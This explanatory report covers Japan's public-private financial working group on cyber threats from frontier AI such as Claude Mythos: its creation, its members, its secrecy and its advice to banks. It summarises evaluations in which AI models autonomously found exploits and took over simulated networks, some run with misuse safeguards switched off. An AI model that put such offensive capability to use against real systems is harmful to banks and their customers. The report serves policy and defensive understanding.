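# Japan's public-private financial working group on cyber threats from Claude Mythos

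## Claude Mythos and the Japanese authorities responsible for banks

Japan's working group on AI-related cyber threats to finance brings together practitioners from financial institutions, technology companies and public bodies. It first met on May 14, 2026. Its secretariat is the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises Japan's banks, insurers and securities firms. The group's members are preparing the financial system for attackers who use AI models as capable as Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and decided not to release to the public.

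### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Large programs always contain some, because programmers make mistakes and some go unnoticed. To do damage with a flaw, an attacker needs a way to make the program misbehave, and the method or code that does this is called an exploit. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, pointed out in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills and that an attacker needs both.

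A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. The software's maker has to learn of the flaw, write the patch and publish it. Then the bank, or the IT vendor that runs its systems, has to test the patch and install it without breaking anything customers depend on. Until the patch is installed, an attacker with a working exploit can get in. Attackers sometimes find a flaw, called a zero-day, before the maker knows about it. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because they can study it to learn where the flaw was and then look for machines that still have it.

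For a long time, attackers were also slow. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many flaws went unnoticed for years because only a few experts could find and exploit them. A model that does this work in hours speeds up attackers, while banks still take as long as before to repair the flaws. Yamazaki, reporting for Reuters on the Japanese response, cited experts who feared that attackers would use new flaws faster than companies could repair them. Banks looked especially exposed because much of their technology is old and interconnected.

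### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026, and attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Both flaws now have patches.

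Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market because of the size of its jump in capability, according to the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. A few weeks later, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to find complex flaws had worried them less than its ability to turn those flaws into the components of an exploit and join the components into a complete attack.

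Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos for defense. Anthropic reasons that other developers, perhaps careless or hostile ones, will soon reach the same capability, so the maintainers of the most widely used software should be able to search it for flaws first. Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and there were no Japanese companies, though Japan's megabanks gained access later. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

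By June 2, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the program's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was admitting about 150 more organizations. In October it announced that existing members would move into a broader scheme that would give vetted security professionals access to newer models.

### Testing the claim

Anthropic sells AI models and so has a reason to advertise their power, and skeptics accused it of exaggerating. The outside evidence that the Japanese documents cite comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One kind is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item, the flag. No model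 could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

Such a challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

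The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI instructed the model to attack and gave it initial access to the network. The network had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once inside, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks presumably have bigger and better-defended systems, so the April result is only indirect evidence about them.

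Kashiwamura (柏村, 2026) repeated this caveat for Japanese readers in *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* ("Can financial institutions stop AI attacks with AI?"), a paper for a think tank in the Dai-ichi Life insurance group, and added the Bank of Spain's remark that broad independent testing of Mythos was still lacking. In Kashiwamura's view, Mythos sped up work that used to depend on skilled groups of hackers but had not made a new kind of attack possible.

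AISI's later tests mostly suggest more danger than its earlier finding did. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, still on undefended networks. Epoch AI says this checkpoint is the version Glasswing participants received on April 7. If that is right, the April figures came from a weaker model than the one partners already had, although ten attempts is a small sample either way.

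On December 1, AISI partly answered the open question about better-protected systems in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a route to a takeover. The two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, by paths the builders had not intended. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so members of the public would not have got the same help from them. Anthropic's models may also perform differently. AISI reported on December 8, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, did not complete the institute's hardest range. Still, the Zero Energy results leave less reason to be reassured by the April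 wording about well-defended systems.

Defenders can use AI too, and tests without defenders probably overstate what attackers would achieve. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time on undefended networks and 0 to 55 percent of the time when AI agents defended them. A defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker off all 15 machines on a simulated military network, but on a simulated company network it only tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of machines lost by 45 percent. Much depended on how well the defenders could monitor the network, which takes ordinary preparation rather than the best model.

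In June, Epoch AI estimated how far Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals. The group combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend. The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but the jump in exploit development looks real.

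The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws is less clear. Recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity across 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos may have contributed to the rise, but Anthropic was also giving out up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. The best evidence for this possibility comes from curl, a heavily audited data transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

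Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was probably better at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. This assessment is less dramatic than Anthropic's, but it still gives banks reason for concern. Epoch AI expected that if such capabilities became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

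Cyber skills like those of Mythos have become more widely available. Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Before the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts by UK AISI's first count and 3 of 10 by a later one, though Epoch AI puts it well behind Mythos Preview at exploits. By August, four publicly released models had solved the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

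All four were closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and run it in private. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That same month Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts but produced no full exploits on a benchmark of 41 browser flaws, where the leading American models produced about 20. Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, and AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures. By this measure, the head start that Project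 Glasswing was meant to give defenders had lasted between five and eight months.

### The authorities and the case for finance

Satsuki Katayama is Japan's finance minister and also its minister of state for financial services, the post that makes her responsible for the FSA. The agency licenses and inspects financial firms and can order them to correct weaknesses. The Bank of Japan, the central bank, runs the system banks use to settle payments with one another and examines the institutions that hold accounts with it. The National Cybersecurity Office, part of the Cabinet Secretariat, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government and critical infrastructure but does not supervise banks. Japan Exchange Group owns the Tokyo Stock Exchange and a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller until a trade is complete.

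The megabanks are Japan's three largest banks: MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank. Reporters asked Katayama on April 22 about a planned meeting on Mythos, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). She named the participants as her FSA team, the Bank of Japan, the megabanks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and described them as the institutions with the greatest responsibility in the matter.

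Two days later, after the meeting that agreed to create the working group, Katayama explained why she treated finance as a special case. In another Financial Services Agency transcript, also titled *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she argued that financial systems are highly interconnected and run in real time, so a cyberattack could spread quickly to the markets and lead to a loss of confidence. Kashiwamura describes the steps in between. Trades stop going through, clearing and settlement run late, fund managers cannot calculate the value of their funds, and investors cannot cash out. Even people who never dealt with the attacked firm have to wait for their money. Losing confidence adds a further danger, because depositors who fear for their bank may withdraw their savings whether or not the fear is justified, and enough withdrawals can bring down a bank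 even if its computers still work.

Katayama said that attacks on logistics companies and manufacturers were serious but had not shaken trust in the financial system. Almost everyone in Japan has a financial account, and these accounts also connect to public systems, so a widespread disruption would affect more than ordinary banking.

Her examples make finance look more different from other industries than it is. Electricity and telecommunications, which she did not mention, are also interconnected and run in real time, and no bank can operate without them. Unlike those industries, finance can suffer a run, so the argument depends more on confidence than on interconnection. It also addresses how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is. The authorities had little evidence about likelihood in April. Yamazaki noted that nobody had reported a breach related to the model. Katayama called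 the danger "a threat that is already upon us", but acknowledged that no one knew where or how the disruption would appear.

A reporter asked whether the discussions would turn to restricting such AI. Katayama doubted that restriction was possible, because access to Mythos was limited for the moment but future systems might be open to everyone, like the Linux operating system. She thought that models this capable might also be useful for defense. The group would therefore consider AI-aided attack and defense in general. Because Mythos had emerged only weeks before, she would not assume that it was the last surprise. She said supervisors were taking the lead because the state must protect finance.

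## How the working group was set up, April to May 2026

Katayama traced her alarm about Mythos to a week of meetings in Washington. Finance ministers and central bank governors gathered there from April 13 to 18, 2026, for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The G7 and G20 also held talks that week. Katayama attended with Kazuo Ueda, the governor of the Bank of Japan.

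### Mythos at the Washington meetings

The war in the Middle East took up most of the week, but officials repeatedly raised Mythos. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, had warned before the opening that the global monetary system was not ready for the risks of AI, according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called Wall Street's leaders together to warn them about the model. News of that meeting alarmed officials and bankers in other countries, who did not know how much Anthropic would share with them, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026).

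Two people familiar with the G7 finance meeting of April 15 told Bloomberg that participants had discussed an international framework for governing AI, reasoning that no country could deal with Mythos alone. One of the two people said there was support for exploring the idea but no clear way to proceed.

The official accounts leave all of this out. France's Ministère de l'Économie (2026), which chaired the G7 talks, listed the Middle East, critical minerals and Ukraine as the subjects. The US Treasury's *Chair’s Statement of the United States G20 Presidency* (2026) is mostly about fertilizer and the economic effects of the war. *2026年IMF・世界銀行春会合およびG20財務大臣・中央銀行総裁会議等の概要* (Ikeda (池田), Yasuda (安田) and colleagues, 2026), an overview of all the week's meetings in the Japanese Finance Ministry's magazine, does not mention AI. Katayama also met Bessent for 20 minutes on April 15, and the Ministry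 of Finance's *Japan-U.S. Finance Ministerial Meeting (April 15, 2026)* (2026) lists oil, currencies and other economic issues as the topics.

This silence is weak evidence against Bloomberg's account, because governments choose what to put in such statements and have reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses in their banks' computers. Katayama also confirmed the gist of Bloomberg's account. She told reporters on April 22 that the chair of the Eurogroup, the forum of euro-area finance ministers, had expressed strong concern about the issue when they met, and Ikeda and colleagues list a meeting with him that week. On April 24 she added that Ueda had heard about Mythos both at a meeting they attended together and among central bank governors. So the ministers and governors discussed it, though nobody has published what any of them proposed.

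### Confirmation on April 22

Bloomberg first reported on April 21 that Katayama planned to meet Japan's biggest banks about Mythos, according to Reuters' *Japan finance minister to meet banks to discuss Mythos AI model* (2026). When a reporter asked her about it the next day, she said she saw no reason to deny it and that the meeting would be at around 1 p.m. on Friday, April 24. According to the Financial Services Agency (FSA) transcript, she said the FSA had approached the institutions itself because it is responsible for keeping the financial system sound and protecting customers.

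She said the participants would compare their assessments and discuss developments in the United States and the concerns that other countries had begun to raise. She did not expect firm conclusions. Asked about further action, she said she wanted to hear from the participants first.

Two days later she proposed creating a new body, and the participants agreed. She began speaking to reporters at 1:22 p.m. that Friday, just after the meeting closed. If the meeting started on time, fourteen people discussed the threat and accepted her proposal in a little over 20 minutes. Officials had probably settled the matter with the banks beforehand, though none has said so.

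### The coordination meeting of April 24

The Financial Services Agency (FSA) hosted the meeting, where public bodies and private companies discussed how the financial sector could better defend itself against AI-aided attacks. The FSA's magazine listed the participants, mostly by surname and office, in *「AI脅威に対する金融分野のサイバーセキュリティ対策強化に関する官民連携会議」の開催* (2026), a notice that the meeting had taken place. Katayama described the megabanks' second representatives as their chief cybersecurity officers.

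| Body | Head or senior representative | Others |
|---|---|---|
| FSA | Satsuki Katayama, minister | Ito (伊藤), commissioner; Yanase (柳瀬), senior official |
| Bank of Japan | Kazuo Ueda, governor | Kamiyama (神山), executive director |
| National Cybersecurity Office | Kadomatsu (門松), senior official | |
| Japan Exchange Group | Hiromi Yamaji, chief executive | Takura (田倉), executive officer for cybersecurity |
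| Mizuho Bank | Kato (加藤), president | Osamu Terai, managing executive officer |
| Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation | Fukutome (福留), president | Shibuya (渋谷), group chief information security officer |
| MUFG Bank | Osawa (大澤), president | Matsushita (松下), managing executive officer |

The National Cybersecurity Office was an addition to the list Katayama had given on April 22. Kato also chaired the Japanese Bankers Association, so the wider banking industry was indirectly represented. Otherwise the meeting was small and drawn from the top of the financial system. Anthropic did not take part, nor did any regional bank, insurer or IT vendor.

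Katayama told the participants that advances in AI called for new preparations and would make the judgment of senior managers more important. She wanted financial institutions to patch vulnerabilities sooner after learning of them and to prepare better for incidents. She then proposed a group of working-level officials and practitioners to develop a common understanding and plan ahead, and everyone present agreed.

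The only account of what the banks said is Katayama's summary, in the Financial Services Agency's transcript. All three megabanks said they were collecting as much information as they could about the scale of the threat. Large companies face enormous numbers of attacks every day, and the banks had so far kept ahead of them by patching and other measures. They now worried about attackers with far greater capabilities. They said a single bank was limited in how well it could work out what that would mean, and they welcomed a forum with the authorities.

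They said they were limited by what they knew. None of them had access to Mythos at that point, so they had to judge it from what Anthropic and outside testers had published. They also depended on other companies for repairs. Katayama said later in the same press conference that the group would need technology companies as well as banks, because the IT industry would have to distribute patches and do the necessary processing. She also wanted the group to include online financial services.

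A reporter suggested that regional banks and *shinkin* banks, which are small cooperative lenders, were especially exposed. Katayama replied that the FSA supervises all of them and must not allow a loss of confidence. She offered no specific help for them that day.

### A "Japanese version of Project Glasswing"

Katayama told reporters that one might call the new group "a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for the financial sector", though the comparison is loose. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for giving members it selects access to a model. The working group is convened by a government supervisor, and its members discuss the threat and how financial institutions should respond. Joining it did not give a bank access to Mythos. On May 13, the day before the first session, the president of Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation's parent company said that his group still had no access,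 according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

In both the working group and Glasswing, competitors cooperate on defense and software companies take part. On May 29, after OpenAI had agreed to let some Japanese institutions use one of its models, Katayama again called the group a Japanese version of Glasswing and said that lessons from using the model could be brought into it (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance and Minister of State*, 2026). She reasoned that vendors working with the largest institutions also work with others, so what they learned on one job could help elsewhere. If so, most members would benefit from the model indirectly.

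The label has caused some confusion, and Katayama added to it. On June 2 she announced that Anthropic had admitted some Japanese institutions to Project Glasswing, and she separately mentioned preparations under "Japan's version of Glasswing". Later in the same Financial Services Agency transcript, she recalled that the participants "in Glasswing" had mainly been the three megabanks when she first spoke about it. She must have meant the Japanese effort, since no megabank belonged to Anthropic's program in April.

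### Restriction, scope and timing

On April 24, reporters asked what the group would do and by when. Katayama doubted that anyone could restrict such models, but said it was still undecided whether the group would discuss restrictions. Another country's finance minister had raised the issue with her in a private meeting, and she thought the American and European authorities had not reached a conclusion either. The FSA would have had little power over a model that an American company had built and limited to a few chosen users, so defense was the part of the problem it could act on.

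The group would also look beyond Mythos. She said the authorities had mostly handled cyberattacks and defense case by case until then, but she had learned from talks with other governments that the scale was now different. She added that Anthropic's competitors would also keep improving their models. She expected international bodies to get involved, including the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

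She declined to name a target date when a reporter suggested the summer or the end of the year, saying only that sooner was better. Even if the group found an answer to Mythos at its current level, she said, it would have to respond to whatever came next. For the same reason, she did not expect the group to meet at regular intervals. An emergency in another country might require a meeting at short notice.

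This was a reasonable position, since later models overtook Mythos Preview within months. It also left outsiders without a date or a product by which to judge the group. The officials worked fast, recruiting the members and holding the first session within 20 days, including the Golden Week holidays.

### The announcement of May 12

Bessent's visit to Japan was not arranged around Mythos. He told Katayama on April 15 that he wanted to come in May, before President Trump's trip to China, according to Jiji Press' *Bessent Aims to Visit Japan in May* (2026). The yen was weak, and currency markets were the main subject when they met, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Finance Chiefs Affirm Cooperation over Forex* (2026). But AI had become a higher priority since their April meeting in Washington. The Ministry of Finance's *Japan-U.S. Finance Ministerial Meeting (May 12, 2026)* (2026) lists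 cyber threats from advances in AI among the topics, while its April counterpart does not.

Katayama and Bessent dined together for about two hours on May 11 and met again the next morning from 9:20 to 9:55. At 9:57, Katayama told reporters that the working group would start on May 14 and that she and Bessent had agreed that allies needed to respond together. She thought China could match the American models within six months or a year but had not done so yet. She believed Bessent shared her view that Western partners had to coordinate closely to keep hostile parties from using such technology as a weapon.

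The FSA put the number of participants at 36, according to the Reuters report *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026). The agency expected them to discuss defensive measures, procedures for when someone finds a vulnerability, and plans for attacks that institutions could not fully contain. The member list it published two days later names 37 organizations, counting both names where two share a line. The 37 include the FSA, which is the secretariat, so the agency probably left itself out of its count.

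By then, the financial authorities were ahead of the rest of the government. Also on May 12, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi cited concern about Mythos and told her ministers to put cybersecurity measures in place as soon as possible, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026). A meeting of the agencies responsible for other critical infrastructure came later.

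### What the United States contributed

Okasaka reported that the group would develop its understanding of the threats "with inputs from the U.S. government". Katayama was more tentative in the Financial Services Agency's transcript of May 12. She called the United States very cooperative and said its government seemed to have built up some understanding and cooperation with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. She said the two countries were "moving in the direction of" having the American side share that information. The agency told Okasaka the same day only that it was considering exchanging information with American and other foreign authorities.

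The information on offer was apparently what American officials had learned from dealing with the three AI companies. Katayama said she had heard that the companies and the US Treasury had made considerable progress on "protocols" over the previous two weeks or so, but did not explain what these covered. The Treasury's own experience with Mythos cannot have been long. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in mid-April the Treasury's technology team was still trying to get access to the model to search for vulnerabilities.

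No published source confirms that the US government gave the working group anything. The Finance Ministry's account of the May talks does not mention the group. The member list includes no American government body, but it does include several American companies, among them Anthropic's Japanese unit and OpenAI. These companies could brief Japanese banks on their own models without going through Washington. American officials did give the G7 finance ministers what Katayama called a "very detailed explanation" in Paris on May 18, according to the Financial Services Agency. They gave it behind closed doors, four days after the working group's first session.

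The best-documented American offer was instead access to Mythos itself. Katayama said on May 22, according to another Financial Services Agency transcript, that Bessent had told her Japan's government and financial sector would get access within about two weeks. Lessons from that access might later reach the working group, but they would come from Japanese institutions using an American company's product, so they would hardly count as input from the US government.

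### The first session and the question of dates

The working group first met on Thursday, May 14. The Financial Services Agency gave the group's purpose and members in *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026), where it also announced that it would not disclose the details of the discussions because they involved cybersecurity information.

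Accounts differ on when the group was established. On April 24 Katayama said the group "has accordingly been established", while Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* reported that the meeting had approved a plan to establish it. On May 12 Okasaka wrote that Japan would establish the group that week. MLex's *Japan moves to address cybersecurity threats from Mythos, frontier AI* (2026) dated the launch to May 14.

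These accounts refer to different steps. By April 24, the authorities, the megabanks and the exchange had reached an agreement, but Katayama acknowledged that day that officials still had to bring in the technology companies and others. On May 12 she announced the starting date, and the group began work on May 14.

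## Who sits in the group, how it works and whom it reaches

When the Financial Services Agency published the names of the working group's members on May 14, it sorted them into four classes.

| Class | Members |
|---|---|
| Financial institutions | MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, Mizuho Bank, Japan Exchange Group, Rakuten Bank, Seven Bank |
| IT vendors | Amazon Web Services Japan, Anthropic Japan, BIPROGY, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan, NEC, Nomura Research Institute, NTT DATA Japan, OpenAI |
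| Industry associations | Financials ISAC Japan; Center for Financial Industry Information Systems; Japanese Bankers Association; Regional Banks Association of Japan; Second Association of Regional Banks; National Association of Shinkin Banks and Shinkin Banks Information System Center; Shinkumi Banks Association of Japan and Shinkumi Federation Bank; National Association of Labour Banks and Rokinren Bank; Life Insurance Association of Japan; General Insurance Association of Japan; Japan Securities Dealers Association |
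| Public bodies | FSA (secretariat), Bank of Japan, Ministry of Finance, National Cybersecurity Office, Japan AI Safety Institute |

Three of the 34 lines on the FSA's list carry two names each, which brings the total to 37 bodies, including the FSA itself.

### What each class contributes

The six financial institutions know from daily work what patching a live banking system involves. Four of them had sent their leaders to the April 24 meeting. The two newcomers are Rakuten Bank, an online bank, and Seven Bank, best known for its convenience-store cash machines. Katayama had wanted online finance in the group, presumably because an online bank cannot send its customers to a branch when its systems are down.

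Japanese and American companies each hold six of the twelve vendor seats. The Japanese companies and IBM Japan build and run systems for banks and securities firms. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop frontier AI. The AI developers can explain what their models can do, and the system builders know how many engineers they could spare if hundreds of patches arrived at once.

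The third class is the largest, with 14 bodies on 11 lines. Most of them represent institutions that have no seat, including every regional bank, insurer and securities firm. They can tell the group what their members can do and pass its advice back to those members. The Center for Financial Industry Information Systems differs somewhat because it writes security standards that financial institutions use for their computer systems.

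Among the public bodies, the FSA and the Bank of Japan deal directly with the banks, and the National Cybersecurity Office connects the group to the rest of the government. The Japan AI Safety Institute presumably contributes knowledge of how to test AI models, as its British counterpart does.

The group includes no association for cryptocurrency exchanges or payment apps, although both handle customers' money online and thieves have robbed exchanges many times. It also has no university researchers or consumer groups. Its members all run, supply or supervise the systems, and none has the job of questioning them from outside.

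### The chair and the secretariat

Osamu Terai, the chief information security officer of Mizuho Financial Group, chairs the group, Okasaka reported. Terai had attended the April 24 meeting, where the banks' leaders welcomed the idea of a forum. Nobody has published the reason for choosing him, but it may be that Mizuho Bank's president chaired the Japanese Bankers Association at the time.

The FSA is the secretariat, but its role is probably larger than that title suggests. Eight days after the first session, it issued the short-term measures, nine pieces of advice to financial institutions. The covering letter, the Financial Services Agency's *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions”* (2026), credits the working group with compiling them. Three dozen organizations are unlikely to have written the text from scratch in eight days, so officials probably drafted much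 of it and the members commented.

The group cannot order anyone to do anything, but banks have good reason to take its advice seriously because their supervisor, the FSA (金融庁), and the Bank of Japan sent it out under their own names as a request. In September 2025 the FSA promised the major banks that it would make clear whether a message was a request it particularly wanted them to act on, a general alert or information they might find useful. The short-term measures are requests, the strongest of these categories, though a request is not legally binding.

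The arrangement is awkward for banks because their supervisor takes part. A bank that tells the group it is months behind with its patches is also telling its supervisor, though having an industry executive as chair may make the conversation easier.

### Secrecy and later meetings

The group has good reason to keep its cybersecurity discussions secret. To help one another, members have to discuss which systems are hard to patch, which run on software that its maker no longer supports, and how long repairs take, all of which attackers would like to know. Banks would also be less frank if depositors could read what they said, and a published admission of weakness might cause the loss of confidence that Katayama wanted to prevent.

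The agency publishes the group's members, its purpose and the advice from the first session, but it withholds more than its reason requires. An intruder would gain little from an agenda or the date of a meeting. The FSA also regularly meets industry associations in private and afterwards publishes the main points it raised, leaving out the replies. It could do the same here. Australia's two financial regulators disclosed at least the scale of their consultations on frontier AI, nine roundtables with more than 600 people from 380 entities, according to Broker Daily's *APRA and ASIC roundtables urge action on frontier AI* (2026).

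Secrecy makes the advice harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell who proposed which measure, whether the vendors resisted the parts about them, or whether the small lenders' associations warned that their members could not keep up.

It is also unclear whether the group is still active, since no public source records a second meeting. On June 16 the FSA (金融庁, 2026) reminded the major banks of the May request and said that the government's coming financial strategy would probably include public-private work against AI threats, but it did not mention the working group. On October 9, after a series of intrusions exposed customers' data, the agency sent financial institutions an alert, *現下の情勢を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化と各種取引申込等における対応について* (金融庁, 2026). In it, the agency told them to keep following its cybersecurity guidelines and the May request, and cited nothing newer from the group.

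The group may well have met again without an announcement. Katayama had said she did not expect regular meetings, but on May 29 she still spoke of bringing lessons from an OpenAI model into the group. The October alert is better evidence of what the group has produced, since the FSA would have had every reason to mention any revised advice in it. The May request called for continual review as AI developed, but five months later the advice in force still came from a single session, held before any megabank had access to Mythos.

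### Members with something to sell

A third of the 36 outside members are IT vendors, which have a commercial interest in what the group recommends. As a short-term measure for systems that a bank cannot patch quickly, the group suggests cloud-based web application firewalls, which filter out malicious traffic before it reaches a website. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft all sell these. The group also recommends replacing software that is no longer supported, which creates work for system builders.

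The AI developers are in an odder position because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop the kind of model that attackers might use and also offer such models for defense. Banks that take the threat more seriously have more reason to want these models. Within three weeks of the first session, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to give some Japanese institutions access to a model. Amari (2026) reported in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* that by August, Japanese banks were working with Google and Anthropic to deploy frontier models for defense. None of this is improper, but some of the group's members became suppliers to other members in the area the group advises on.

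The group would have struggled without vendors and AI developers. Banks depend on vendors to repair their systems, and in May only the developers knew the newest models in detail. A group of only banks and officials could have asked for faster patching without learning whether anyone had the staff to do it.

The text they produced also does not read much like a sales document. It names no vendor's product and does not tell banks to buy or use an AI model, though it does say they should work toward automating vulnerability management in the medium to long term. It cites the British AI Security Institute as evidence of the threat, including the institute's caveat about well-defended systems, and gives no figures from Anthropic or OpenAI. Several measures are unwelcome to vendors, since they call for banks to check whether their suppliers have enough people and whether their maintenance contracts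 cover urgent patches.

So the published text shows little sign that vendors shaped it for their own benefit. A subtler bias is possible, because large vendors and large banks may both see spending as reasonable when a small lender cannot afford it, and a group with this membership might not notice. Neither the member list nor the request mentions a rule for handling commercial interests.

BBSec, a security firm outside the group, began selling a package of services on June 5, two weeks after the request, to help financial institutions comply with it, according to クラウド Watch's *BBSec、「フロンティアAIによる脅威」を踏まえた金融庁・日銀の通達で金融機関に求められる対策の支援サービスを提供* (2026). For a bank with few security specialists of its own, buying such a service may be the practical way to act on the request, but it adds to the cost of complying.

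### How the advice reaches small institutions

Japan has three kinds of cooperative lender below the regional banks. Shinkin banks serve local people and small businesses. Credit cooperatives, or *shinkumi*, do similar work and are generally smaller, while labour banks serve unions and their members. The working group includes two bodies for each kind of lender, its national association and a central institution that provides shared services, but not the lenders themselves.

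The pairing matters because many small lenders do not run their own core systems and instead keep their accounts on systems run by a shared computing center. The Shinkin Banks Information System Center, a member of the group, does this for shinkin banks. One unpatched flaw in a shared system exposes every lender that uses it, but when the center installs a patch, it protects all of them, including those without a security specialist.

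Under the short-term measures, lenders that share a system should agree with its operator in advance on who does what, and make sure the operator reports to them on how quickly it patches. A small lender therefore mostly has to ask the right questions and understand the answers, which is less work than patching but still takes someone who knows the subject.

The ninth measure is to collect and share information about frontier AI. News comes out faster than a single institution can follow, so the group advises institutions to gather it from industry groups, the authorities and Financials ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center) Japan, where member financial firms exchange information about attacks and defenses. It also advises institutions to describe their own practices to one another.

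This may be the most useful of the nine measures for small lenders, because it lets them learn from what megabanks have already worked out. It is also among the easiest to ignore. A bank that explains how it handled a flaw reveals something about its systems and helps its competitors, and it could benefit from what others share without contributing anything itself. The measure sets no minimum for what members should share, and if the largest banks hold back, the others will have little to learn from.

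The FSA reaches lenders more directly through its regular meetings with industry associations, and its published notes show what it told each kind of lender. The earliest notes are from its meeting with the shinkin banks' association on April 24, the day Katayama and the heads of the megabanks agreed to create the working group (金融庁, 2026). Of the 21 subjects the FSA raised, the one on cybersecurity covered hijacked brokerage accounts, online banking fraud and the future switch to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Two others encouraged the banks to use AI in their business. The notes do not mention Mythos or frontier AI. The officials may have prepared their points earlier, but the shinkin banks' representatives heard nothing on the subject at this meeting while the largest banks were discussing it with the minister.

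The labour banks received the fullest briefing. On May 28 the FSA (金融庁, 2026) told them that AI might find many vulnerabilities quickly and shorten the time before attackers used them. It asked them to rethink their defenses on the assumption that attackers have AI. It said older measures were still useful and that the first priority was to carry out the basic ones promptly. The agency also promised to share the results of the group's discussions, in a suitable form, with institutions outside the group. It had already issued those results six days earlier, in a request that the notes do not mention. The text of the briefing was probably out of date by the time of the meeting.

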